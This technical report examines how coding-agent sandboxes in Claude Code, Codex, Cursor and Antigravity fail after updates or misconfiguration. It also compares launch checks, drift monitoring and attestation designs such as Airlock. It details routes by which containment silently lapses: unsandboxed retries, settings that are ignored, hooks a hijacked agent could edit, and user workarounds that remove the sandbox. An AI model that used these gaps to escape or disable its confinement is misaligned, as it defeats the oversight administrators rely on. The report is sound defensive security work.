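On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two programs, bubblewrap and socat. Socat passes a command's network traffic to a proxy that checks each destination. If either program is missing, the sandbox can't start. Claude Code can then continue without it (failing open) or refuse to run (failing closed).

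By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and until March 2026 it did so without warning. If a user set `sandbox.enabled` to `true` on a machine without bubblewrap, Claude Code ran every command with the user's full access. Anthropic listed a security fix for this "silent sandbox disable" in version 2.1.78, on 17 March, and added a warning at start-up. Eight days later, version 2.1.83 introduced `failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes Claude Code exit with an error if the sandbox is turned on but can't start.

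A warning that commands are running without a sandbox helps only if someone reads it. Nobody is watching when a scheduled job runs, and a developer who sees the same warning every morning may stop noticing it. In May, Anthropic told users that Claude Code "shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing". By October the same passage no longer mentioned the warning, though the program may still show it.

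To make the sandbox a condition of using the agent, Anthropic recommends that administrators put three keys in managed settings:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first key turns the sandbox on, and the second stops Claude Code from starting without it. The third applies when a command fails inside the sandbox. Normally Claude may retry the command outside the sandbox, because some tools can't work within its limits. Setting the third key to `false` prevents this retry.

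Failing closed has drawbacks. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so with `failIfUnavailable` on, the agent exits at start-up on every Windows machine where the developer isn't using WSL2 or a container. Settings delivered from Anthropic's servers apply to everyone in an organisation, so one change meant for Linux laptops could stop all the Windows developers from working. Anthropic suggests sending the settings only to Macs and Linux machines through device management, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container. On Linux, a missing package used to produce a warning, but now Ana can't start the agent until someone installs the package.

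The `failIfUnavailable` setting also covers only the parts that Claude Code requires. An optional filter stops sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets, the channels that programs on one machine use to communicate. A command that can open Docker's socket, for example, effectively has access to the whole machine. At least some copies of Claude Code evidently lacked the helper that applies this filter before 4 April 2026, when Anthropic added it to both the npm and native versions and described the change as "restoring unix-socket blocking". The sandbox can start without the filter, so `failIfUnavailable` wouldn't have prevented the gap.

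Managed settings can also fail to arrive when an organisation delivers them from Anthropic's servers, because Claude Code has to fetch them. A bug that Anthropic fixed on 19 March kept some of them, including the default permission mode, from taking effect at start-up if Claude Code had saved a copy during an earlier session. In April, Anthropic added `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which prevents Claude Code from running without fresh settings by making it wait for them and exit if it can't get them. With this setting, a network failure can stop people from using the agent.

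### Ubuntu's limits on user namespaces

An operating system upgrade can leave bubblewrap installed but unable to work. Bubblewrap relies on user namespaces, a Linux kernel feature that gives an ordinary program administrator-like powers inside a closed-off environment. Malicious programs can use those powers to attack the kernel, so Ubuntu 24.04 restricted the feature by default. It did this through AppArmor, which uses profiles to control what each program may do.

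Ubuntu's developers explained in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* that they planned no exemption for bubblewrap because anyone could use it to start any program in a new namespace, which would defeat the restriction. This kernel protection therefore disabled bubblewrap, which other software used to protect itself. *Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* recorded the resulting "Operation not permitted" and "Permission denied" errors in April 2024.

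Ubuntu later added a profile for bubblewrap, which had side effects. In *Apparmor*, a user named klo reported that an update to the AppArmor package had introduced the profile and that some desktop applications, including the password manager KeePassXC, could no longer save files. Ubuntu's developers rated the bug critical for version 24.04. No AI agent was involved, but the case confirms that a system update can change how a bubblewrap sandbox behaves while the application inside it stays the same.

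The same profile later caused problems for Codex. Version 0.115.0 made bubblewrap the default sandbox on Linux and included its own copy. According to OpenAI's *codex-rs*, the system's copy at `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked on the affected Ubuntu machines, but a copy in another location failed with permission errors. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy. The release also broke Codex on WSL1, the older version of WSL, because WSL1 can't create the namespaces. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) includes an April change that replaces an obscure bubblewrap error with a message that WSL1 is unsupported.

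In all these cases the failure was visible because commands or applications stopped working. *Unblocking Claude Code Sandbox bwrap issue* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Claude Code user's sandbox mode "kept stopping at random times" until the user traced the error to AppArmor and added a profile.

No known public report describes an Ubuntu upgrade that silently left a coding agent unconfined. This is probably because Claude Code's start-up check looks for missing programs, and bubblewrap is present on these machines, so the sandbox turns on and each command runs into an error. If an upgrade removed bubblewrap or socat, Claude Code would by default show its warning and continue without a sandbox, but no known report describes that either.

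Commands that fail this way can still run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code normally allows a second attempt without it. According to Anthropic, a user in Manual mode gets a prompt marked "unsandboxed" for this attempt, unless an existing rule already allows the command. The mode that bypasses permissions shows no prompt. These retries affect only the occasional incompatible tool when the sandbox works, but they could affect the whole session when AppArmor makes every sandboxed command fail.

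Cursor has had the same problem with Ubuntu. A reply in *Linux update no longer runs in sandboxed mode*, on Cursor's forum, calls it a known issue on Ubuntu 24.04 and later and on related systems such as Linux Mint, and points users to an AppArmor profile for Cursor's sandbox. In *AppArmor cursor-sandbox profile incomplete on Linux*, a user warns that every upgrade of Cursor's Debian package overwrites manual corrections to the profile. A Debian user reports in *Shell Sandbox preflight fails (Exit 101)* that Cursor's sandbox worked in earlier versions but failed in 2.6.13. After several updates, that user's machine listed the package containing the profile as removed, although the profile was still on the disk.

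When Cursor's own sandbox can't start, its command-line agent falls back to an allowlist, a list of commands that can run without approval. Mac users discuss this in *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, named after the on-screen message. In a reply, someone apparently on Cursor's staff explains that users can still approve commands but don't get full isolation. A newer version seemed to fix the problem for one user, but another had to restart their terminal program before the message disappeared. The second user then chose to run a command in the sandbox, and it created a file in their home folder, outside the project. This was a single test, and the sandbox may have allowed writes there, but the user was right not to take the missing message as proof that the sandbox was working.

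The agents respond quite differently when a sandbox can't do its job:

| Agent | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before 2.1.78 | a required program is missing | commands run unsandboxed, with no warning |
| Claude Code from 2.1.78, by default | a required program is missing | a warning, then commands run unsandboxed |
| Claude Code with `failIfUnavailable` | a required program is missing | the agent exits at start-up |
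| Claude Code on Ubuntu 24.04 | AppArmor blocks bubblewrap | commands fail, and Claude may try them outside the sandbox |
| Codex 0.115.0 on Ubuntu | AppArmor blocks Codex's own bubblewrap | commands fail |
| Cursor's command-line agent on a Mac | the sandbox is unavailable | a notice, then approval by allowlist |

### A Windows agent with a macOS sandbox

A faulty release can break a sandbox on a machine that has everything the sandbox needs. In *Windows*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the agent on a Windows 11 computer began putting `sandbox-exec` in front of every command after an update to Antigravity. `sandbox-exec` is the macOS tool that starts a program under Seatbelt. Windows doesn't have it, so even a request for the Python version failed, and the agent kept trying.

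The update may not have been the only cause. The user had also cleared Antigravity's saved data to fix a problem with choosing a model, and suspected that the program had then set itself up for the wrong operating system. But two people reported the same error on Linux, one while connecting from a Mac, and neither mentioned clearing data. A later reply recommended a new version without explaining the fault.

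The fault happened to stop the affected commands from running at all, so the agent couldn't do any damage with them. The user noticed immediately and could copy the exact error message into a bug report.

The risk came from the workarounds. The Windows user turned off a group of shell features, after which the agent stopped using the wrapper. Another user in the thread traced the problem to having Strict Mode on. The macOS wrapper could never have contained the agent on Windows, so removing it did not reduce protection. But people trying to get back to work may also disable a sandbox that a later release would have repaired.

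This happened after another Antigravity update. In *Linux sandbox*, a user on Ubuntu 24.04 reports that commands stopped working after they installed version 2.1.1. They had ruled out AppArmor's restrictions and a long list of permission problems, and concluded that the fault was in Antigravity's own sandbox component. A follow-up post suggests changing the agent's security mode from "Sandboxed" to "Full access" as a workaround. The poster acknowledges that "you're not repairing the sandbox, you're removing it". Even if Google fixes the sandbox in the next version, anyone who followed this advice may still be running the agent without it until they change the setting back.

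Claude Code's release notes contain examples of sandbox restrictions silently failing to apply. Managed settings can come from several sources, some with higher priority than others. Around 1 May, Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code ignore two restrictions from lower-priority sources if the higher-priority source had no sandbox section (release note reposted in Matins, 2026). The restrictions were `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which limits sandboxed commands to network addresses the administrator has approved, and `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which stops developers from adding their own exceptions to limits on reading files.

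Until a fix in April, Claude Code silently ignored an entire settings file if a permission rule in it shared its name with certain built-in JavaScript properties, such as `toString`, according to Anthropic's release notes. If that file also turned on the sandbox, the user presumably lost the sandbox too.

An old version of Claude Code can have a similar effect, because it can't enforce restrictions that Anthropic added later. For example, `strictAllowlist`, which blocks sandboxed commands from reaching any unlisted host, requires version 2.1.219 or later. In Claude Desktop's notes for 17 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that sessions now wait for the app's new copy of Claude Code to download after an update. Previously, they could start "a much older copy left on the computer". In deployments that use another company's model service, an older copy can still start if the download takes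 too long.

None of these faults would have stopped anyone's work, and the release notes don't show how long each lasted or whether it caused harm.

### When a setting comes to cover less

A vendor can also deliberately change what a setting covers, and announce it. The settings file on Ana's machine stays the same but no longer has the same effect.

Claude can write mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic, any process a mod starts runs outside the sandbox, so it matters whether someone has to approve a new mod. On 4 November 2026, Claude Code still asked the user before turning on a mod that Claude wrote, and Anthropic added a record of the user's answer.

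Five days later, Anthropic removed the question in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and in bypass mode, which skips most permission prompts. The change applies "even with managed allowUnsandboxedCommands: false or allowManagedDomainsOnly", which suggests that either setting had previously kept the question in place.

Anthropic defines `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` as a rule about commands that Claude runs, and that meaning hasn't changed. An administrator could easily read it more broadly, as a guarantee that nothing the agent produces will run outside the sandbox. But in the two affected modes, code that the agent has written can now start unsandboxed processes without anyone's agreement. The release also tightened `dontAsk` mode, which refuses actions that would otherwise need approval, so that mods Claude writes no longer load there.

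Few people would have noticed the change. A developer in auto mode expects not to be asked for approval. An administrator who compared the installed settings with the intended ones would find them identical. A test command run through Claude would still be sandboxed, because the change affects mods, not commands.

That leaves the release notes, where the line about mods was fourth of 26 under "Changed" on 9 November, directly after new wording for an option to upgrade to a more expensive plan. Reading every list is also a lot of work, because Claude Code went from version 2.1.207 on 11 July to 2.1.326 by 17 November, almost one version number a day on average.

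Other changes have both loosened and tightened the sandbox. Before version 2.1.260, turning off unsandboxed second attempts also confined the commands that users typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt. Now those commands run outside the sandbox in most sessions. This matters less than the change to mods, because the person types the command and could run it in any other terminal. Since version 2.1.285, a project's settings can no longer allow unsandboxed second attempts if the user has forbidden them.

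Administrators use configuration profiles to set up applications on Macs, either for one user or for the whole machine. Since the Claude Desktop change of 17 November, which Anthropic marked as "breaking", the application ignores the user's profile if the Mac has a machine profile. If an organisation had split its settings between the two, those in the user's profile no longer apply.

Anthropic told administrators to move any settings they still needed, such as data retention periods, before updating. The change would weaken containment if the only copy of a restriction, such as a list of folders where Claude may work, was in the user's profile, though the change isn't specifically about sandboxes. The profile stays on the Mac, so a list of installed profiles would look correct. Claude Desktop's diagnostic report lists the lost settings, but only after the update. The app can restart by itself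 to install updates, so some Macs may have updated before their administrator read the notice.

A missing restriction doesn't produce an obvious symptom, as some other losses would. For example, if the user's profile contained the connection to another company's model service, losing it would usually make Claude open its ordinary sign-in page.

Users were much more likely to notice a change Anthropic had made four days earlier. Claude Desktop began asking for approval before most sandboxed commands in two of its permission modes, so scheduled tasks could stop and wait for an answer. Anthropic released the change with instructions for restoring the old behaviour. Stricter settings interrupt people, so vendors are likely to hear about them quickly.

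### What bug reports can measure

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin et al., 2026) provides the largest count of faults in these agents. It uses bug reports from the public GitHub pages of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and includes only reports that the projects had closed by 12 December 2025.

The team kept 3,864 of 6,051 closed bug reports: 2,343 for Claude Code, 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI. Two researchers independently checked which reports to keep, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. The team then developed its categories from a sample of 600 reports, 200 for each agent, and applied them to the rest. It labeled each report by the bug's type, cause, symptom and location in the agent.

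Functional bugs, in which a feature didn't work properly, made up 67.0% of the reports. Usability problems accounted for 17.9%, compatibility for 7.6%, performance for 5.9% and security for 1.7% (66 reports). The researchers also sorted the reports by cause and attributed 15.9% to configuration and set-up. That group includes 104 reports of installation and update problems, or 2.7% of the total.

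None of the categories is specific to sandbox failures. Zhang and colleagues could have put a sandbox that stopped working after an update under security, under installation and update problems, or under settings that don't persist, a symptom in 74 reports. The same report can appear in more than one of these counts, because type, cause and symptom are separate labels. The 2.7% therefore can't be used as an estimate of how often updates remove a sandbox, nor the 1.7% as an upper limit.

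The selection could also have excluded relevant cases. The researchers removed reports they attributed to misuse or configuration errors, and a sandbox that fails because bubblewrap is missing can look like either. More importantly, people can only report bugs they notice, and throughout the study period Claude Code gave no warning when a missing program kept its sandbox from starting.

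## Checking containment when the agent starts

The self-updater that bypassed claude-sandbox installed a genuine copy of Claude Code, so security tools that look for altered or counterfeit programs would have found nothing wrong. Catching this kind of failure requires a launch check, which tests whether the agent is inside its sandbox when it starts.

### What a signed release proves

With each release of Claude Code, Anthropic publishes a manifest, a file that lists a checksum for each computer type's version of the program. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the checksum. Anthropic has also signed the manifest with a cryptographic key since version 2.1.89, but earlier releases have only the checksums.

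To check her copy, Ana downloads Anthropic's public key and compares its fingerprint with the one in the documentation. She uses the key to verify the manifest's signature, then computes the checksum of her copy and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the checksums match, her copy is identical to the program Anthropic released under that version number. The program itself is also signed on macOS and Windows, but not on Linux. Linux users who use Anthropic's installer therefore depend on the manifest, while apt, dnf and apk check their packages automatically.

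The checksum protects Ana from a tampered download. But it depends only on the file's contents, and claude-sandbox runs the same program that Anthropic's installer provides. The check therefore gives the same result whether the program starts inside the sandbox or outside it.

Checking whether Anthropic published the first `claude` on PATH would give the wrong result in both of Ana's cases. While her sandbox works, that file is the wrapper, a script Anthropic has never published, so the check fails. After the update removes the sandbox, the file is Anthropic's own program, so the check passes. A healthy report from `claude doctor` doesn't show that the sandbox works either, because the command examines the installation and settings without starting a session.

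An old release also passes the check, even if it can't enforce restrictions that Anthropic added later. Administrators can use managed settings to stop Claude Code from starting if its version is outside a chosen range. This blocks outdated copies, but an up-to-date copy can still run unconfined.

GitHub's *artifact attestations* are signed statements that developers can publish to link a program to its source code and build instructions. GitHub's documentation warns that they are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure". Unlike launch attestation, they don't cover how the program started on a particular machine.

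### A marker from the wrapper

The simplest launch check looks for a sign that the wrapper ran. When claude-sandbox's wrapper starts Claude Code, it sets the environment variable `IS_SANDBOX` to 1. Nothing else in the project sets this variable, so a copy of Claude Code started another way shouldn't have it.

Both hooks that the maintainer added in June 2026 read this variable. The start-up hook gives its warning if the variable is missing. If the variable is present, the hook runs nine more checks, such as whether GitHub or Anthropic tokens have leaked into the session and whether the folder where containers keep secrets is empty. Claude Code doesn't allow a start-up hook to stop a session, so this hook can only warn.

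The prompt hook only checks whether the variable is 1, and it blocks the prompt if it isn't. Ana could still open an unconfined session by accident, but she couldn't give it any work.

claude-sandbox makes two exceptions. Both hooks skip sessions in the web version of Claude Code, which runs in Anthropic's own sandbox and never sets the variable. A developer who deliberately wants to work without the sandbox can also turn the block into a warning. The warning at the start of the session still appears, because the maintainer wants unconfined work to be possible "but never silent". If Ana turned off the block in her shell's start-up file to get through one difficult afternoon, though, all her later sessions would have only the warning.

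The hooks have to work when the wrapper doesn't run, so they can't be part of the wrapper. The maintainer put them in Claude Code's managed settings, in a file under `/etc`. Claude Code reads that file itself, whichever project folder it starts in. The hooks would therefore have run in the copy that bypassed the wrapper, detected that the variable was missing and blocked the first prompt.

An earlier version of claude-sandbox put its hooks in the user's own settings. The maintainer moved them to managed settings because a user could delete them by accident, and because the user's settings folder is writable from inside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent could have changed them. Only an administrator can now edit the hooks or the scripts they run. The installer adds the hooks to any managed settings a company already has. It leaves developers' own hooks on, although Claude Code has a setting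 that allows only the administrator's.

The variable is weak evidence that the agent is contained. The wrapper sets it and a script that Claude Code runs reads it, so it shows that the wrapper ran but not what the sandbox restricts. If a new version of the wrapper set the variable but accidentally left a folder exposed, every prompt would still go through. The nine extra checks might catch the mistake, but they would only produce a warning.

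An update to Claude Code could also disable the check. If Anthropic changed how hooks work, or if a bug made Claude Code ignore the managed settings file, nothing would block the prompt. Claude Code had a bug of the second kind until April. By contrast, if an update to the wrapper renamed the variable, the hook would block every prompt, and Ana would notice immediately.

For a more thorough test, the user can run `/verify-sandbox` inside a session. According to claude-sandbox's *Verify the sandbox*, the command makes 18 checks on the running process, one for each protection. If all pass, Claude makes ten attempts to break out or get information it shouldn't have. The command reports an error if any of the 18 checks fails, so a project can also include it in its automated tests.

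The nine checks at the start of a session are a subset of these 18, but the two sets don't share any code. claude-sandbox's *Keep the integrity-check surfaces separate and self-contained* (2026) explains that the maintainer wanted each set to be readable on its own. The two lists can therefore become inconsistent, which the maintainer accepts because an outdated check at the start of a session leads to "at most a missed warning". The hook that blocks prompts doesn't depend on them.

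The full test also needs maintenance. When the maintainer added limits on network access, one value in the test's output began to look alarming although nothing was wrong. The documentation now explains that value, but it lists a check of the network limits themselves as a future addition.

Anyone who installs claude-sandbox gets these hooks. The maintainer describes the failure that led to them, but doesn't report any case since then in which they stopped an accidental launch.

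### Trying something that should fail

A launch check can also test the sandbox directly by attempting an action the sandbox should block. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent that does this every time it starts.

Parallax divides an agent into two processes. One communicates with the language model and has no access to the machine's files and almost none to the network. The other, the engine, performs the actions the model requests, but only after a separate validator has approved them. This protection depends on the first process's sandbox working. If the sandbox is misconfigured, the model's process may be able to act without the engine, and nothing on screen would show it.

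Before the user can type anything and before the program contacts the model, the first process therefore tries to:

- write a file to the machine
- read a file that it knows exists
- connect to a network address that isn't allowed
- reach the engine through the system's list of running processes

If any of these attempts succeeds, Parallax does not start. The engine records the results in a tamper-evident log, so someone investigating an incident can look up the state of the sandbox at the time.

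This test is much better evidence than a marker. A forbidden action would succeed whether the sandbox is missing because a wrapper didn't run, the program ignored a setting, or the operating system stopped enforcing a rule. However, the test only covers the actions it tries. If an update exposed only one folder and the test file was in another, Parallax would start normally.

A forbidden action can also fail for reasons other than the sandbox blocking it. If Ana's laptop is offline, a forbidden connection fails with or without a sandbox. On the Ubuntu machines where AppArmor blocked bubblewrap, a similar test of Claude Code's sandbox could have passed because every sandboxed command failed. Adding an action that should succeed would help tell a working sandbox from a broken one.

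In Fokou's design, the agent process tests its own containment. This is reasonable at startup, because the model hasn't yet had a chance to influence the process. However, the program that starts must include the probes. OpenParallax, Fokou's open-source implementation, is a single file that launches further copies of itself as the agent and the engine, so an update can't replace the agent and leave a separate wrapper behind. A faulty update could still remove both the probes and the sandbox.

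Fokou leaves the integrity of the program file and of the update process to other measures, such as signing. A signature is useful here in a way it wasn't for Ana, because it can show that the file is the release that contains the probes, and the probes can then show that the sandbox works.

OpenParallax is less strict about its classifier, a small model that recognises suspicious actions. The validator can use the classifier, but the user has to download it separately. If it is missing at start-up, the program gives a single warning and falls back to simpler rules. An update that lost the classifier would therefore weaken the validator without stopping the agent.

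Fokou's main evaluation sent 280 test cases directly to the validator, which blocked 98.9% of the attacks in its default configuration. This measures how well the validator screens proposed actions, not how well the launch probes work. Testing the probes would involve breaking the sandbox in various ways and counting how often the probes stopped Parallax from starting.

### Relying on an earlier test

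Another approach is to test the sandbox in advance, store the result, and refuse to launch the agent without that result. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) does this in a benchmark that compares coding agents working under different instructions. Containment protects the benchmark's scores, because an agent that found the reference solutions could copy them.

Before a run, Hickey's test scripts try to reach the network, read protected files and write to places that should be off limits. They also plant a canary, a harmless piece of data that should never reach the agent, and test the route the agent uses to compile code. The driver, the program that launches the runs, starts only if the latest result of each test is a pass. Each pass must also include a hash, or checksum, of the script that will run the agent. If Hickey edits that script, the hash changes and the old passes no longer count.

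A stored pass applies only to the machine as it was during the test. A vendor update to the agent or a change to macOS could invalidate the result, and the driver wouldn't detect it because the script's hash would stay the same.

Hickey starts a specific version of the agent by its full path so that updates don't change which version runs. Hickey writes that a link on PATH would follow each new installation and "silently" change the version in the middle of an experiment. As a result, the benchmark used a version two releases older than the one a PATH search would have found. Fixing the version makes the stored result more useful, because the agent that runs is the one Hickey tested.

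The paper discloses a problem that the tests missed. According to the documentation inside one scoring program, the program ran in a sandbox. Hickey searched the code and found no other trace of a sandbox, and the program had been running without one.

In another case, a test passed but covered too little. It tried to read protected files through the shell, and the sandbox blocked it. Hickey took this as proof that the agent couldn't read those files, but the agent's built-in file-reading tool doesn't go through the shell, so the sandbox didn't apply to it. Anthropic documents a similar limitation for Claude Code. Hickey later examined 278 recorded runs from one part of the project and found no attempt to use the tool on a protected path, but warns that this doesn't mean the files were protected.

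Hickey then added permission rules for the file-reading tool. With the rules off, the planted data appeared in the agent's final message, but once they were on, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file. The run with the rules off is easy to leave out, but without it, a pass might only mean that the test can't detect a missing protection.

A later audit of Hickey's pre-run tests in the newest part of the benchmark found that 124 runs had launched without any test of the operating system's sandbox. The sandbox's settings were in place, and Hickey had tested the hooks that check the agent's commands, but the sandbox test didn't exist until after those runs had finished.

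The audit doesn't show whether the sandbox was on during the 124 runs. Hickey calls that layer "unmeasured" because a test today can't establish what was in force then. Requiring every test to pass doesn't help if nobody has written the relevant test.

Results for one vendor's agent also don't carry over to another's. The benchmark was supposed to run without network access, but Google's Gemini client gave the agent web search results in five scored runs. Hickey removed those runs from the comparisons and corrected the paper's abstract, which had described the network limit as if it applied to every agent.

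SaltBench offers better evidence than claude-sandbox or Parallax about how a launch check works in practice, because Hickey used it for hundreds of runs and published its failures. It is still one researcher's account of their own system.

### The difference between a check and attestation

All three launch checks can catch an accident on the machine where they run, but they are less useful to anyone elsewhere. Suppose Ana's employer wants to give its source code only to sandboxed agents. Her laptop could report that the launch check passed, but the employer would have to trust the laptop's software to be correct about this, and that software may be faulty.

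Launch attestation is evidence that a separate party can verify about how a program was started. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier compares it with expected values. A relying party, such as the employer's server, uses the result to decide whether to grant access.

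Birkholz and colleagues write that the claims in layered attestation are normally "not self-asserted". Each layer measures the next one before starting it. For example, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, which then hashes the operating system's kernel. The kernel could do the same for an application. On Ana's laptop, something beneath Claude Code would have to record which program started and what limits applied to it, and sign the record with a key that Claude Code couldn't use.

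| Method | What produces the evidence | Who or what verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Anthropic's release process | the user |
| claude-sandbox's marker | the wrapper | a hook that Claude Code runs |
| Parallax's probes | the agent's process, before it contacts the model | the same program |
| SaltBench's stored results | test scripts, before the run | the program that launches the run |
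| Launch attestation | hardware or software beneath the agent | a separate party that knows the expected values |

Researchers don't always use "attestation" this strictly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an "attestation plane" that compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with approved versions just before the model runs. The comparison happens within a single process in a simulation, and the paper acknowledges that a signature "would add nothing" because no separate party produces the measurement. In the terms used here, this is a launch check, and it wouldn't detect a missing sandbox because it doesn't measure the program file, the container or the host machine.

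Real attestation can also cover too little. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) argues that current uses mostly concern a few parts of a system, which an attacker could exploit to mislead the party relying on the attestation. The paper proposes combining evidence from several layers.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that closely resembles Ana's. Some processors can run sensitive code in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't read. Attestation normally covers the code inside the enclave but not the program that calls it, so an attestation report can be valid even when the wrong program is making the call. In Ana's case, claude-sandbox's wrapper was intact throughout the incident, so an attestation that covered only the wrapper would have been accurate even though Claude Code was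 running somewhere else.

Sasaki and colleagues say that checking the calling program's signature isn't enough, because it is hard to connect the verified file to the process making the call. The program may also load other code while it runs. They instead add a trusted background service that measures the calling program each time it uses the enclave. They built a prototype for Intel processors and checked the protocol with a formal proof tool, but it is not a product for coding agents.

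### Attestation in research prototypes

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, describes the most complete design for attesting an agent's sandbox. The design runs the agent in one virtual machine and a supervisor in another. The supervisor has the rules for file and network access, the user's credentials and a log of the agent's actions. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk that it can use independently, so its requests have to go through the supervisor.

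Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host computer's operating system. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology, CCA. When the two machines start, trusted firmware hashes each one's initial state, including its kernel and start-up options. Each machine's policy specifies the hash the other must have. If both hashes match the policies, the firmware connects the two machines and prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.

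The supervisor's machine can then get a token from the firmware to give a third party as evidence. The token identifies the supervisor's software and the agent's machine, and shows that the private connection between them is in place. It includes a fresh value so that a verifier can recognise an old token. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy.

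Ana's unconfined agent worked normally because nothing required evidence that the wrapper had run. If the employer's server required a token, it would refuse an agent running outside Airlock, because that agent wouldn't have one. The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and gives the agent substitutes, so a copy started outside Airlock couldn't log in unless Ana had left another set of credentials on her laptop.

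Airlock exists only as a prototype. No commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available when the team built it, so they tested its functions in an emulator and its speed on a small development board that imitates CCA in software. They ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on 12 tasks, six times each. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%, and turning on the supervisor's most secure form of logging added another 4%. The team leaves versions for AMD and Intel processors to future work.

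Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software remains uncompromised. They also assume that the verifier knows the correct measurements and that the user has chosen suitable rules. If Ana's rules let the agent read every file and reach every website, Airlock could still produce a valid token for a sandbox that barely restricted the agent.

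A simpler form of attestation already works on hardware that developers can rent. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) prove that a particular guardrail (a program that checks an agent's actions or answers) was running when the agent produced a response. They put the guardrail and an OpenClaw agent in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's system hashes the guardrail's code and signs the hash, which users can compare with one they compute from the published code.

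When the team changed a line of the guardrail, the hashes did not match in any of the ten trials. The method therefore catches a developer who runs the wrong version, whether by mistake or deliberately. It slowed responses by about a third on average, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one.

Jin and colleagues stress that this is not proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and people can trick them. The hash also doesn't cover the agent, which the system loads later, so the agent must not be able to run arbitrary commands in the same protected environment. They suggest limiting the agent to text instructions that can't run as code, but a coding agent needs to run commands. Airlock avoids this problem by putting the agent and the supervisor in separate machines.

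Updates can cause false alarms in any system that compares hashes, because a legitimate new version changes the hash just as tampering would. Sasaki and colleagues cite tests of Keylime, an open-source attestation system for servers, in which unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on healthy machines. Generating the list of expected values automatically reduces these false alarms.

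In Airlock, a new kernel for either machine would change that machine's hash, so the other machine's policy would need to change too. An update to the agent might not affect the hashes, because the agent loads after the initial measurement. It also wouldn't remove the sandbox, because the supervisor is in a different machine.

Someone would have to give the verifier the new expected values before an update reached people's machines. If the values arrived late, the employer's server would lock out everyone who had installed an approved update. An administrator might be tempted to let developers back in by accepting whatever hashes their machines reported, but the server would then also accept a machine whose update had gone wrong.

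## Checking for drift between launches

A launch check tests one session as it starts. Ana can't use it to find out what changed on her machine last Thursday, and an update could disable the check as well as the sandbox. She also needs to look for drift, meaning differences that develop over time between the setup she intended and the one she has. This requires a record of the setup from a day when she knew the sandbox worked.

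### What to record

For Ana's claude-sandbox setup, the record could contain:

| What to compare | Expected result | Should a Claude Code update change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every `claude` on PATH, in order | only `/usr/local/bin/claude` | no |
| The file at `~/.local/bin/claude` | no such file | no |
| The wrapper's checksum | same as when she installed it | no |
| The order of folders on PATH | same as when she installed the wrapper | no |
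| Managed settings | same as the administrator's approved copy | no |
| An attempt to read a protected file | blocked | no |
| Claude Code's version | the last version she tested | yes |

A new version number is a reason to repeat the other comparisons. A difference in any other row needs an explanation.

For the first two rows, Ana can use commands from Anthropic's troubleshooting page. `which -a claude` lists the copies on PATH, and `ls -la ~/.local/bin/claude` shows what is at the standard location. A link into `~/.local/share/claude/versions/` means Anthropic's launcher is there. For most users, "No such file or directory" means they haven't used Anthropic's installer, but on Ana's machine it is the correct result. `which` can miss aliases, so `type -a claude` is safer in Bash and Zsh.

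Ana should run these commands outside the agent, because claude-sandbox makes the program appear at the standard location inside the sandbox. She should also repeat them in each terminal or editor where she starts Claude Code, since PATH can differ between them.

`/doctor`'s report of a custom launcher can help detect drift in some layouts. If Ana's wrapper were at `~/.local/bin/claude`, the report would belong in her record, and its disappearance would suggest that something had replaced the wrapper. With claude-sandbox, that location has no custom launcher before the failure and has Anthropic's own launcher afterwards, so `/doctor` doesn't report a custom launcher either time.

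The active policy can be harder to record because it may not be in a file on the laptop. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes how companies can keep settings for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, in a private repository. Copilot fetches them each time a developer signs in, holds them in memory and refreshes them every hour. So a disk scan wouldn't show which settings were in force, although the repository's history would show who changed them and when.

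A week later, GitHub (2026) added two ways to put the same settings on the device itself, through device-management software or in a file. The record should therefore include where the settings come from as well as their contents. Every key in Copilot's settings file is optional, so a file that has lost a restriction can still pass a validator that checks only the format.

### File-integrity monitoring and frequent releases

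Security teams often use file-integrity monitoring to detect unexpected changes. A monitor such as the open-source program AIDE records the checksum, owner and permissions of each file it covers, and the target of each link. It later recomputes these values and reports any differences, including new and missing files. Some monitors run this comparison on a schedule, and others react when the operating system reports a change.

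During the claude-sandbox incident, the wrapper never changed, so a monitor that covered only the wrapper would have missed the extra copy of Claude Code in `~/.local/bin`. A monitor that also covered that directory would have detected the copy at its next scan.

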